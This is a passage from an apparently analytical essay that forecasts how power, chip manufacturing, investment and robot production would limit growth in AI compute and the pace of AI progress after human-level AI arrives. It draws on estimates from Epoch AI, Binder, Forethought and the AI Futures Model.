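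Nuclear power will add little before the 2030s. Conditional deals between data center companies and developers of small reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in about a year, according to Development Docket's *Data Center Electricity Demand Surged 17% in 2025, Will Double by 2030* (2026). But Razzouk's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that construction began on only a little over 12 gigawatts of reactors worldwide in 2025. Reactors usually take more than five years to build.

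Elon Musk favors putting data centers in orbit, where they would have plentiful sunlight and need no land permits. Patel doesn't expect this to make sense before the 2030s. About 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need repair or reseating after installation, so operators would have to test them on Earth, take the system apart, launch it and start it again. If that took six months, it would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year life. More importantly, orbital data centers would need the same scarce chips, so they would help only if power on Earth limited growth more than chip supply did.

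### Is power the limit, or just expensive?

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, with power likely to become the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Bengio and colleagues restated this finding in the *International AI Safety Report* in 2026. However, it concerned single training runs, which need much less power than all the world's AI chips combined. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, but developers could spread a run across several sites.

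By December 2025 Epoch AI had become less worried about power. It argued that US electricity supply had stagnated because demand had stagnated, and that companies willing to pay for chips would also pay for power, which costs about a tenth as much as the chips. It expected power shortages to delay construction by months but not years. Patel agrees, arguing that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an hour on an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50.

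The evidence from 2026 is mixed. NYU DRI reported that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity planned for the year faced delays or cancellation. The utility AEP Ohio paused new data center connections. The IEA said in April that shortages of energy equipment and chips had both worsened over the past year. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers.

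However, power is arriving at the biggest sites. Abilene was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. In November its servers could draw 824 megawatts, or about 1.15 gigawatts with cooling, so it was a few months late. Shortages further up the supply chain also suggest that chips are the tighter limit for now. If power were tighter, unused chips would pile up and their prices would fall. Instead, memory prices have risen sharply and TSMC has sold out its capacity. Epoch AI reports that the cloud company CoreWeave used to take about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and cut that to weeks during 2025.

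Epoch AI's optimism does not carry over directly to the running example, however. It assumed that US AI data centers would need 100 gigawatts by 2030, and was skeptical of estimates near 250. In the middle case, US data centers would need about 250 gigawatts of *new* power from 2026 to 2030. The main sources would provide less than that:

- Large gas turbines: 60 gigawatts a year for five years, of which US buyers get 30% and can rely on 80%, gives 72 gigawatts.
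- Solar: five years at the 2024 rate of 40 gigawatts, divided by five, gives 40 gigawatts.
- Flexible demand: 76 gigawatts.

The total is about 190 gigawatts, even if AI gets all of it. American companies could outbid foreign buyers for turbines, but most of the remaining 60 gigawatts would probably have to come from on-site engines and fuel cells. There won't be enough if the IEA is right about on-site power, but there will be plenty if Patel is right.

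### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that construction delays would slow compute growth even if investors remained willing to pay. The argument has two parts.

Nobody knows how much an AI system with a thousand times as much compute would earn, and building it might cost a thousand times as much. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to commit to increases of about tenfold at a time, and to see what each one earns before deciding on the next.

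Construction time is the second limit. A small AI company can rent chips within days, but a larger one has to wait for chips, buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories to be built.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
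| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors then wait longer for results before paying for the next step, so the delays accumulate.

The essay's example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion of compute in 5.3 years, around 2030. Accounting for lengthening lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035.

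The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the first tenfold increase took one year longer and the next took two years longer than that 2.9-year pace, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in about 2033. Epoch AI considers a smaller effect plausible, and acknowledges that companies can shorten lead times by spending more or applying for permits before they have the funding.

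So far, growth has been faster than even the version without delays. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Construction has also been faster than the essay predicted. The essay put the opening of Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that the site will reach 1.6 gigawatts of server power in 2028.

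The assumption that investors would wait was wrong. OpenAI signed large contracts before it had the money to pay for them, and cloud companies put down deposits years ahead. Investors could also see returns before a data center was finished, because better models earned more on existing chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The argument could still prove right at larger scales. OpenAI forecasts that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the capacity would cost $600 billion at Patel's price, which is above the level at which Epoch AI expects companies to need new fabs. Growth at single sites may already be slowing. If the record for power at one site kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, it would rise from 1.04 gigawatts in November 2026 to about 3.6 in mid-2028. The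 largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2.3. To be ready by then, a larger site would probably have to be under construction already, though Epoch AI could have missed one.

A shortage of workers could also slow construction. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, so building 100 gigawatts at once the same way would take over 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" but expects companies to ease it by assembling whole rows of servers, with their cooling and power equipment, in Asian factories.

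### Finding the binding limit

Compute can grow only as fast as its scarcest input allows. To find that limit, we can estimate how many gigawatts of new AI chips each input would allow in each year, and take the smallest number. This is better than comparing growth rates, because AI's electricity supply can grow faster than total capacity if AI takes a larger share of it, as it has with the world's wafers. A Stanford course page, for example, compares growth rates and names energy as the limit because energy capacity grows 15% a year while chip production grows 45%.

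For the running example, the estimates are as follows:

- **Money.** Spending grows 60% a year from $2.4 trillion in 2028 until it reaches 5% of world output, and each gigawatt costs $50 billion.
- **Chips.** These are the middle-case figures for fab output.
- **Power with little on-site generation.** US supply grows by 190 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, and the rest of the world adds enough to keep the US share at 70%. Dividing by 1.3 gives about 207 gigawatts of chips over the five years. Starting from 25 gigawatts in 2026, yearly additions can then grow 25% a year.
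- **Power with much on-site generation.** Companies also install 200 gigawatts of on-site generators by 2030, enough for 133 gigawatts of demand with 50% to spare. Yearly additions can then grow 46% a year.

Both power estimates assume growth of 20% a year after 2030. All figures in the table are gigawatts of new AI chips.

| Year | Money | Chips | Power, little on-site | Power, much on-site | Smallest, little on-site | Smallest, much on-site |
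|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 48 | 49 | 39 | 54 | 39 (power) | 48 (money) |
| 2029 | 77 | 69 | 49 | 79 | 49 (power) | 69 (chips) |
| 2030 | 123 | 94 | 62 | 115 | 62 (power) | 94 (chips) |
| 2031 | 158 | 124 | 74 | 138 | 74 (power) | 124 (chips) |
| 2032 | 166 | 160 | 89 | 166 | 89 (power) | 160 (chips) |

If on-site generation stays small, power is the limit in every year. If it grows as Patel expects, chips are the limit from 2029 on. The second case fits 2026 better, since chips are scarcer than power today, but it requires hundreds of gigawatts of ordered generators to be built and running.

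Several of the limits are close together, so small changes in the assumptions can change which one applies. If chip shortages raised the cost of a gigawatt by a quarter, money would be the limit in 2029 and 2032 even with plenty of on-site power. The table also assumes that developers start enough data centers before human-level AI arrives. Those they start afterward will mostly open in late 2030 or later, so if investors are cautious in 2027 and 2028, additions in 2029 and 2030 will be lower than the table shows.

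Adding up the yearly additions gives an estimate of how much total compute could grow. Suppose companies keep every chip running and each new gigawatt does 1.2 times as much computing as one bought the year before. The world's AI compute would then grow about eightfold from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032 if chips are the main limit, and about sixfold if power is. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving faster, by about 40% a year. If this continued, growth would be about 14-fold and 10-fold, respectively.

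## Estimating how human-level AI would change the supply of chips and power

The estimate that compute could grow six- to eightfold in the four years after 2028 assumes that people still design the chips and build the fabs and power plants. Human-level AI could take over the design work as soon as it arrives, but construction would also require robots, which take time to make. The running example therefore depends on how long AI and robots would take to add noticeably to the supply of chips and electricity.

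### How fast an automated economy could grow

Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it. If AI and robots did all the work, factories could make the workers too, and growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this speed from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

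If people consumed nothing, all output would go to three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the new equipment needed each year is *g* times the existing equipment. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*, using a method that originated with John von Neumann.

An example with a single industry shows how this works. Suppose that producing $1 a year uses up 50 cents of inputs and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out every year. After paying for inputs and 7 cents of replacements, the industry has 43 cents left for new equipment:

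*g* = (1 − 0.50 − 0.07) / 0.70 = 0.61 per year

With continuous reinvestment, output doubles every ln(2) / 0.61 = 1.1 years. This example uses invented numbers, but the US tables give the same rate if labor is free and plants run their current hours.

Labor would still cost a little, because someone has to build the robots and the chips that control them. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer study behind Binder's essay, adds this cost and then several others. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

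| What the estimate includes | Doubling time, current hours | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and their computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer mines and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The headline result of doubling about once a year therefore requires the economy to reinvest nearly all its output. If it reinvested half, it would double every 20 months, according to Binder.

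The result also depends more on cheap robots and computing than the essay suggests. In the longer study's figures, making them ten times as expensive raises the doubling time at current hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, though Binder writes in the essay that this would not slow growth significantly.

Other assumptions make the estimate too cautious. It assumes that factories keep the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around expensive human workers. Factories without people need no offices, parking or driver's cabs, and when labor is cheap it can make sense to use simpler machines and more workers, as American industry did in the 1940s. Allowing for such changes might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though this figure depends on much rougher guesses about how much engineers could redesign factories and equipment.

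### Why the first doubling takes longer

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Machinery accounts for 1.1% of US output today but would account for 17% in the fastest-growing mix, so the economy would have to change what it produces before it could grow this fast.

Binder models this transition with a simplified table of 71 sectors. The model keeps consumption at or above today's level and calculates which industries to expand first. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output.

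| Assumptions | Electricity doubles after | Doubles again after another |
|---|---|---|
| Current hours, no construction delay | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Around the clock, no construction delay | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, half-year delay, at most half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

Under the most plausible combinations of assumptions, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second takes about half as long. If construction took a year and people reinvested only 30% of output, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Tearing down shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

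Time in the model starts when AI and robots can do all the work and investors begin to redirect their money. In practice, both would take a while after human-level AI arrived. On the other hand, the economy of 2028 will already produce more chips and power equipment than the economy in the model.

AI would need only a small part of that first doubling. In the middle case for chip supply, the AI chips installed from 2029 to 2032 need about 580 gigawatts of new power. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so increasing supply by one sixth would be enough if data centers outbid everyone else for the new power.

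Running existing plants day and night gives the largest quick gain in the model, shortening the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4. A turbine factory that closes at night could add a shift before it had any robots. Fabs can't do the same because they already run around the clock. Human-level AI is therefore likely to ease the power shortage sooner than the chip shortage.

Clean power would be slower to expand. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double every 1.5 years at the costs expected for 2030, compared with every 0.9 years for one that kept using fossil fuels and had enough of them. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and the reply agreed. Data centers that run all night would need much more storage, or gas or nuclear plants.

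### A simple model of the first doubling

A formula with three inputs gives nearly the same timing as the 71-sector model. Suppose investors set up a fully automated sector with capital *K*, meaning its robots, factories and power plants. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The rest of the economy produces *Y* a year and sends it a share *f*:

change in *K* per year = *gK* + *fY*

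Starting from nothing, the capital after *t* years is:

*K* = (*fY* / *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes *c* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* = *cY*. Solving for the time gives:

*T* = ln(1 + *cg* / *f*) / *g*

The United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings, equipment and other physical capital, which is roughly the most that investors could redirect. With *f* = 0.13, *g* = 0.6 and *c* = 3, close to the US ratio of capital to output:

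*T* = ln(1 + 3 × 0.6 / 0.13) / 0.6 = 4.5 years

The second doubling then takes a little under two years. The next table gives the time to the first doubling for other values.

| Share of output invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 8.0 years |

The date of the doubling depends only logarithmically on the starting investment. At *g* = 0.6, each tenfold cut in that investment delays the doubling by ln(10) / 0.6 = 3.8 years, so investing 130 times less delays it by eight years. This delay matters little to whether an industrial explosion can happen at all, but in a forecast of the years right after human-level AI, it can make the difference between a large effect and none.

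If AI spending continued on its current trend, it would be about 1.7% of world output in 2028. If investors put the same share into automated industry from the start of 2029, and the growth rate of 0.6 held worldwide, output would double by late 2036. If they invested 13% instead, it would double by mid-2033.

The formula is a little pessimistic because it assumes the new sector needs capital worth three years of the old economy's output to match that economy. A sector that grows 0.6 a year from its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, so it would need less than two years' worth, which brings the date forward by almost a year. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that investors can turn any kind of investment into robots and factories, since a construction company that builds houses can't immediately switch to making machine tools.

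### How fast robot production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots industry could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. That pace is a poor guide to future growth because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of more established types grows more slowly, doubling every ten months for four-legged robots and every eight years for industrial arms.

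One way to estimate the effect of a rush of demand is to look at earlier ones. In the Second World War, the yearly growth factor for US fighter plane production rose from 1.25x to 2.8x. Across the most comparable cases, the growth factor rose to 1.4–2.2 times its earlier level. If demand for humanoid robots took off at the end of 2027, growth like this would bring output to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

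Counting factories and parts gives a lower estimate. With unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, which caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. Makers could plausibly expand reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

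Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable three years after such a surge, and 5–10 million is plausible. They would expect more than 15 million only if things went unusually well. In the running example, these figures apply to the end of 2031. Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the factories, so AI-run industry might produce more.

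Binder's transition model, run around the clock, has about 20 million robots in use by year four. Production of 5–10 million robots a year at the end of year three, still growing quickly, would bring the total fairly close to 20 million a year later. The two methods are largely independent, so their agreement makes a total in the low tens of millions by the end of 2032 more believable.

Fabs would need only a tiny fraction of these robots. The US chip industry may be short of about 90,000 skilled technicians by 2030. A robot that works all 8,760 hours of a year works as many hours as more than four people, so about 20,000 robots could fill the gap if they were as skilled as the technicians. A shortage of robots is therefore unlikely to limit chip production.

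### The three feedback loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can increase its own supply of compute. In each, better AI improves one part of AI development, which leads to better AI. The table includes their rough odds that each loop would speed up over time on its own, and their estimates of how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

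| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of speeding up | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Chip and equipment design | Many months to adapt fabs and print chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Years to build fabs | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

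A feedback loop speeds up if doubling the effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. Chip production would very likely speed up, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, and even a slight improvement in robot technology would then make growth accelerate. In chip technology, each past doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, which suggests that this loop would speed up too. However, much of that effort went into equipment and experiments that AI can't replace by thinking.

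AI is expected to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software is entirely digital, and AI companies can observe their own work and train AI on it. Chip designers rely on knowledge that experienced engineers pass on in person, and their experiments take place in the physical world, while production also needs robots.

The limits in the last column are too far away to matter for the running example. For software, the authors assume that the first human-level AI takes about 10^29 operations to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human uses to learn. They guess that software efficiency might improve by another seven orders of magnitude beyond that of human learning. Chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and a millionfold near the physical limit on energy use. The energy that people can capture on Earth limits chip production.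 Compute headroom over four years is less than one order of magnitude, so the delays matter far more than the limits.

Better software doesn't change the supply of chips, and whether it could drive a takeoff alone is a separate question. Of the other two, chip technology should have an effect first, because a better design gets more computing out of the same wafer and so needs no extra EUV machines. In a growth model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods. But the model assumes that tasks only humans can do never become a bottleneck, which is what skeptics about chips dispute.

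### The case that fabs would barely speed up

By one estimate from inside the chip industry, human-level AI would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20% to 30% over the first two or three years. The estimate assumes AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Even then, the capacity of the most advanced fabs would grow 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%.

Assembling an EUV machine takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. ASML's suppliers also have to expand, and grinding a mirror takes the same time whether a person or an AI plans the work. Fresh concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and fabs test new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only with use.

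A new fab then has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. A small change in one step of the process can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers can't fully simulate these interactions, so they run real wafers, look for the cause of each defect, adjust the process and run more wafers. Raising the yield has usually taken one or two years for the newest processes. AI could do the analysis almost instantly, but the wafers would still take months to pass through the fab.

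On this view, robots would add little to chip production. Machines already do nearly all the work in an advanced fab apart from maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars could do enormous damage, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them.

Raising the growth *rate* by 20% to 30% would leave capacity only 8% to 11% higher after three years. At 14% a year, capacity grows to 1.48 times its starting level in that time, and at the faster rates it grows to 1.59 to 1.65 times. The claim therefore implies that human-level AI would hardly affect chip production in its first three years.

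The 14% baseline looks low. ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines in use by about 25% a year from 2026 to 2028 even without human-level AI, though newer processes would offset part of that gain. The estimate also gives ASML's output as 65 machines a quarter in some places, but ASML's own figure for 2026 is about 65 a year.

The 20% to 30% estimate is a judgment from experience and wasn't calculated from the delays. A rough calculation shows how it could be about right for raising yields. Suppose each round of learning takes three months to run the wafers and one month to analyze them. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, a round takes three months instead of four, and learning speeds up by a third. AI could do better by running many experiments at once, but these would use wafers that would otherwise become chips to sell.

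The proposed test of the estimate is whether ASML could increase production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML was already studying an increase to 110 by 2028 using its existing clean rooms, so part of the apparent physical limit was organizational. AI could find improvements of this kind, such as a better layout. The case seems sound for the first two or three years, when most of the capacity depends on earlier orders. It applies much less to later years, when AI and robots could have expanded ASML's suppliers as well.

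### Why other industries may double faster than chipmaking

Long delays limit growth even when an industry is extremely productive. Suppose an industry makes *r* dollars of new equipment a year for every dollar it has, and new equipment takes *L* years to start working. Today's additions then come from the smaller industry of *L* years ago, so the growth rate *g* satisfies:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

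With *r* = 1, an industry with a one-year delay doubles every 1.2 years, and one with a three-year delay doubles every 2.0 years. Making the slower industry twice as productive only cuts its doubling time to 1.5 years. Robot factories and gas engines have delays of about a year or less, while a fab and its EUV machines take two or three years. General industry could therefore double well before chip production does, and shorter building times would help chipmakers more than cheaper labor.

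One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought it quite plausible that advanced chips would hold back the whole economy, because nobody knows whether huge spending can make up for the long lead times of such a complex industry. The reply was that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by producing more in advance, although a chip bottleneck might be hidden within one of the study's larger sectors.

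Both sides are partly right, because they have different demands for chips in mind. The robots and AI workers in Binder's calculation need few chips. The calculation assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, so one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, can replace over a hundred workers. A gigawatt of these servers could do the work of about 11 million people, and the chips made in 2028 in the running example could do the work of more than 500 million. But the brain estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low. If it is a hundred times too low, the 2028 chips would replace only about 5 million workers.

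AI developers would want far more chips than it takes to run robots. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centers account for about 0.5% of output, while the middle ceiling on AI spending in the running example is 5% of world output. An automated economy could therefore grow quickly with modest chip production and still leave developers short of compute.

Producing more in advance works for an industry that has been growing fast for years. It can't help in 2029 and 2030, because chipmakers would have needed to order the extra machines before human-level AI arrived.

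Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic about the early years. It describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, followed by robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, and eventually by nanotechnology. The first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That is hard to reconcile with Binder's transition, in which electricity takes four or five years to double. Better-directed workers could get more out of existing plants, but a tenfold increase would need far more machines and power unless AI found much more efficient ways of making things.

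### Whether an industrial explosion is likely

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but indicate very little about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the input-output tables, which show how fast factories could multiply if their owners reinvested heavily and governments gave permission, but not whether owners and governments would do so.

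Binder does give separate reasons to expect it. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would bring its owners enormous profits. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and a country that refused them would fall behind countries that allowed them. Slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years, which Binder calls a rounding error beside the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

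The running example fixes the arrival date, so a delay of a few years matters. If companies took three years to adopt robots widely, hardly any of the effect would come before 2032. Rivalry between countries is a good reason to expect an industrial explosion eventually, but it is weak evidence about whether governments would approve new power plants and factories in 2029.

People may also still have to do some tasks. Binder argues that if they had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This argument works better for cleaning than for making chip equipment, since a laid-off accountant couldn't quickly join the specialists at Zeiss who make the mirrors for EUV machines. If AI couldn't learn their skills either, a few people could limit the whole chip supply.

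### When the effect would start to matter

The table compares three cases for the running example, in gigawatts of new AI chips a year. The first extends the middle case for chip supply to 2034 and holds AI's share of EUV machines at 60% after 2032. In the second, the number of EUV machines grows a quarter faster from 2029 on, in line with the skeptical estimate. In the third, AI doesn't affect EUV deliveries until 2031, after which they double every year.

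| Year | No help from AI | Growth a quarter faster | Deliveries double yearly from 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 94 GW | 98 GW | 94 GW |
| 2031 | 124 GW | 135 GW | 124 GW |
| 2032 | 160 GW | 182 GW | 181 GW |
| 2033 | 188 GW | 221 GW | 272 GW |
| 2034 | 218 GW | 265 GW | 454 GW |

The skeptical and optimistic cases give almost the same output in 2032, despite completely different assumptions about what AI can do for fabs, because new machines raise total output only gradually. The assumptions become important in 2033, and by 2034 output in the optimistic case is 1.7 times as high as in the skeptical one. If deliveries began doubling in 2030 instead, output in 2032 would be 237 gigawatts, but ASML and its suppliers would have to expand within about a year of human-level AI arriving.

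Better chip designs could help sooner. The estimate of eightfold growth in compute by the end of 2032 assumes that computing per gigawatt improves 1.2x a year. If AI doubled the pace of improvement from 2030, computing per gigawatt would improve 1.44x a year, and compute would grow about 12-fold. That is less than the 14-fold growth that would follow if energy efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. Until 2032, uncertainty about ordinary progress in chips is about as large as the likely effect of human-level AI.

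Money could become the limit again if chip output grew as fast as in the optimistic case. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 454 gigawatts would cost $23 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2034 if the economy grew at ordinary rates. Either chips and data centers would have to get much cheaper, or the industrial explosion would have to raise the spending ceiling too. Both are plausible if robots do most of the building. But in the simple model with a growth rate of 0.6, the whole economy first doubles in 2033 at the earliest, and only if investors redirect nearly all physical investment at once.

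For the running example, a reasonable estimate is that human-level AI starts to improve chip designs noticeably after one or two years and electricity supply after two or three. Adding much to the number of chips would take about four years, until late 2032 or 2033. If investors or governments hesitate for a year, the gains in power and chip production would come about a year later.

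## Converting compute growth into the speed of AI progress

In the running example, the world's AI compute grows six- to eightfold in the four years after human-level AI arrives, or 1.6x to 1.7x a year, which is much slower than today. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress needs more compute and how much AI researchers can achieve without it.

### Two ways that compute improves AI

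More compute lets a developer train larger models, which are usually better. It also lets researchers run more experiments, in which they train models with and without a new idea and keep what works. The algorithms they find make every later training run more efficient, so both channels raise effective compute.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts recent annual growth at 1.5x from better chips, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, which multiply to about 11x. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms contribute 45% of the total, though some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as 6x a year.

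If algorithms kept improving 3x a year whatever happened to compute, a complete stop in compute growth would cut the pace of progress to 45% of its recent rate. But fewer new chips also mean fewer new experiments. At the other extreme, algorithmic progress would slow in proportion to compute growth. The table shows both cases, and its last two columns give the factor by which AI researchers would have to speed up algorithmic progress to restore the recent pace.

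| Compute growth over four years | Pace if algorithms are unaffected | Pace if algorithms slow in proportion | Speed-up needed, algorithms unaffected | Speed-up needed, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0% | 2.2 | Impossible |
| 6-fold (power is the limit) | 64% | 34% | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 8-fold (chips are the limit) | 67% | 39% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 14-fold (chips, with faster efficiency gains) | 73% | 50% | 1.6 | 3.2 |

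Without help from AI systems doing research, progress in the running example would continue at between a third and two thirds of its recent pace. With that help, it could easily be faster than it is today. This comparison slightly understates how fast a leading developer could progress, because its computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while if it takes a larger share of the chips.

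### What the AI Futures Model implies

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts two milestones: an Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2026, one of the model's developers used it to calculate what would happen if compute stopped growing.

The calculation starts from interviews and surveys, which suggest that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Research effort here is whatever sets the speed of algorithmic progress, so cutting it by a factor of 2.5 overnight would make algorithms improve 2.5 times more slowly. For other amounts of compute:

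growth in research effort = 2.5^(log₁₀ of growth in compute)

Experiment compute has been growing about 3x a year, which multiplies research effort by 2.5^0.48 = 1.55 a year. Without AGI, the model's developers expect compute growth to slow to about 2x a year by 2030, which would reduce that multiplier to 1.3. Human labor matters less, since a hundred times as many coders would only double research effort, or perhaps triple it with other research staff included. Labor growth of 1.5x to 2x a year therefore multiplies research effort by 1.1 to 1.2. At middle values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labor, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

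Sustaining the pace of AI progress requires growing effort because ideas get harder to find. A team of constant size with constant compute would keep making discoveries, but each one would improve algorithmic efficiency by a smaller percentage. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would gradually fall toward 30% of what it would have been.

These results use one forecaster's settings. The last column measures the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, a different period from the takeoff defined for the running example.

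| Growth in experiment and training compute | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as expected | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

The stop in 2027 makes the wait for an Automated Coder about four times as long. Roughly, algorithmic progress runs at about half speed on average over the following 12 years, and because training runs also stop growing, about half of the remaining progress is lost. Overall progress therefore runs at about a quarter of the speed it otherwise would.

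Stopping compute growth in 2029 delays automated coding far less than stopping in 2027. A stop cancels future purchases but takes away no chips, so the shortfall in research effort builds up gradually. By the formula, if compute would otherwise have raised research effort 1.4x a year, effort is too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2.7 after three and 29 after ten. A developer that stops in 2029 has had two more years of growth, so it owns between four and nine times as much compute as one that stopped in 2027. It also has only about a year of ordinary progress left before it can automate coding, so the shortfall has little time to grow. The later stretch to superintelligence still triples in length because the shortfall is larger by then.

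The running example is milder than the last row of the table because compute growth slows rather than stops, and slows only after human-level AI has arrived. Experiment compute grows eightfold over four years, which raises research effort 2.3-fold. In an uninterrupted boom, it would grow 39-fold and raise research effort 4.3-fold. A fivefold shortfall in compute therefore causes less than a twofold shortfall in research effort. Training runs would also be up to five times smaller, which algorithmic progress of 3x a year would offset in about a year and a half.

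The ratios between these runs are more reliable than the dates. Changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The estimated slowdown of the takeoff from a freeze may also be slightly too small, because the model leaves out AI's own improvements to chips, which would make an uninterrupted takeoff faster.

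### A forecast of task length under slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, makes progress depend more strictly on compute. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone:

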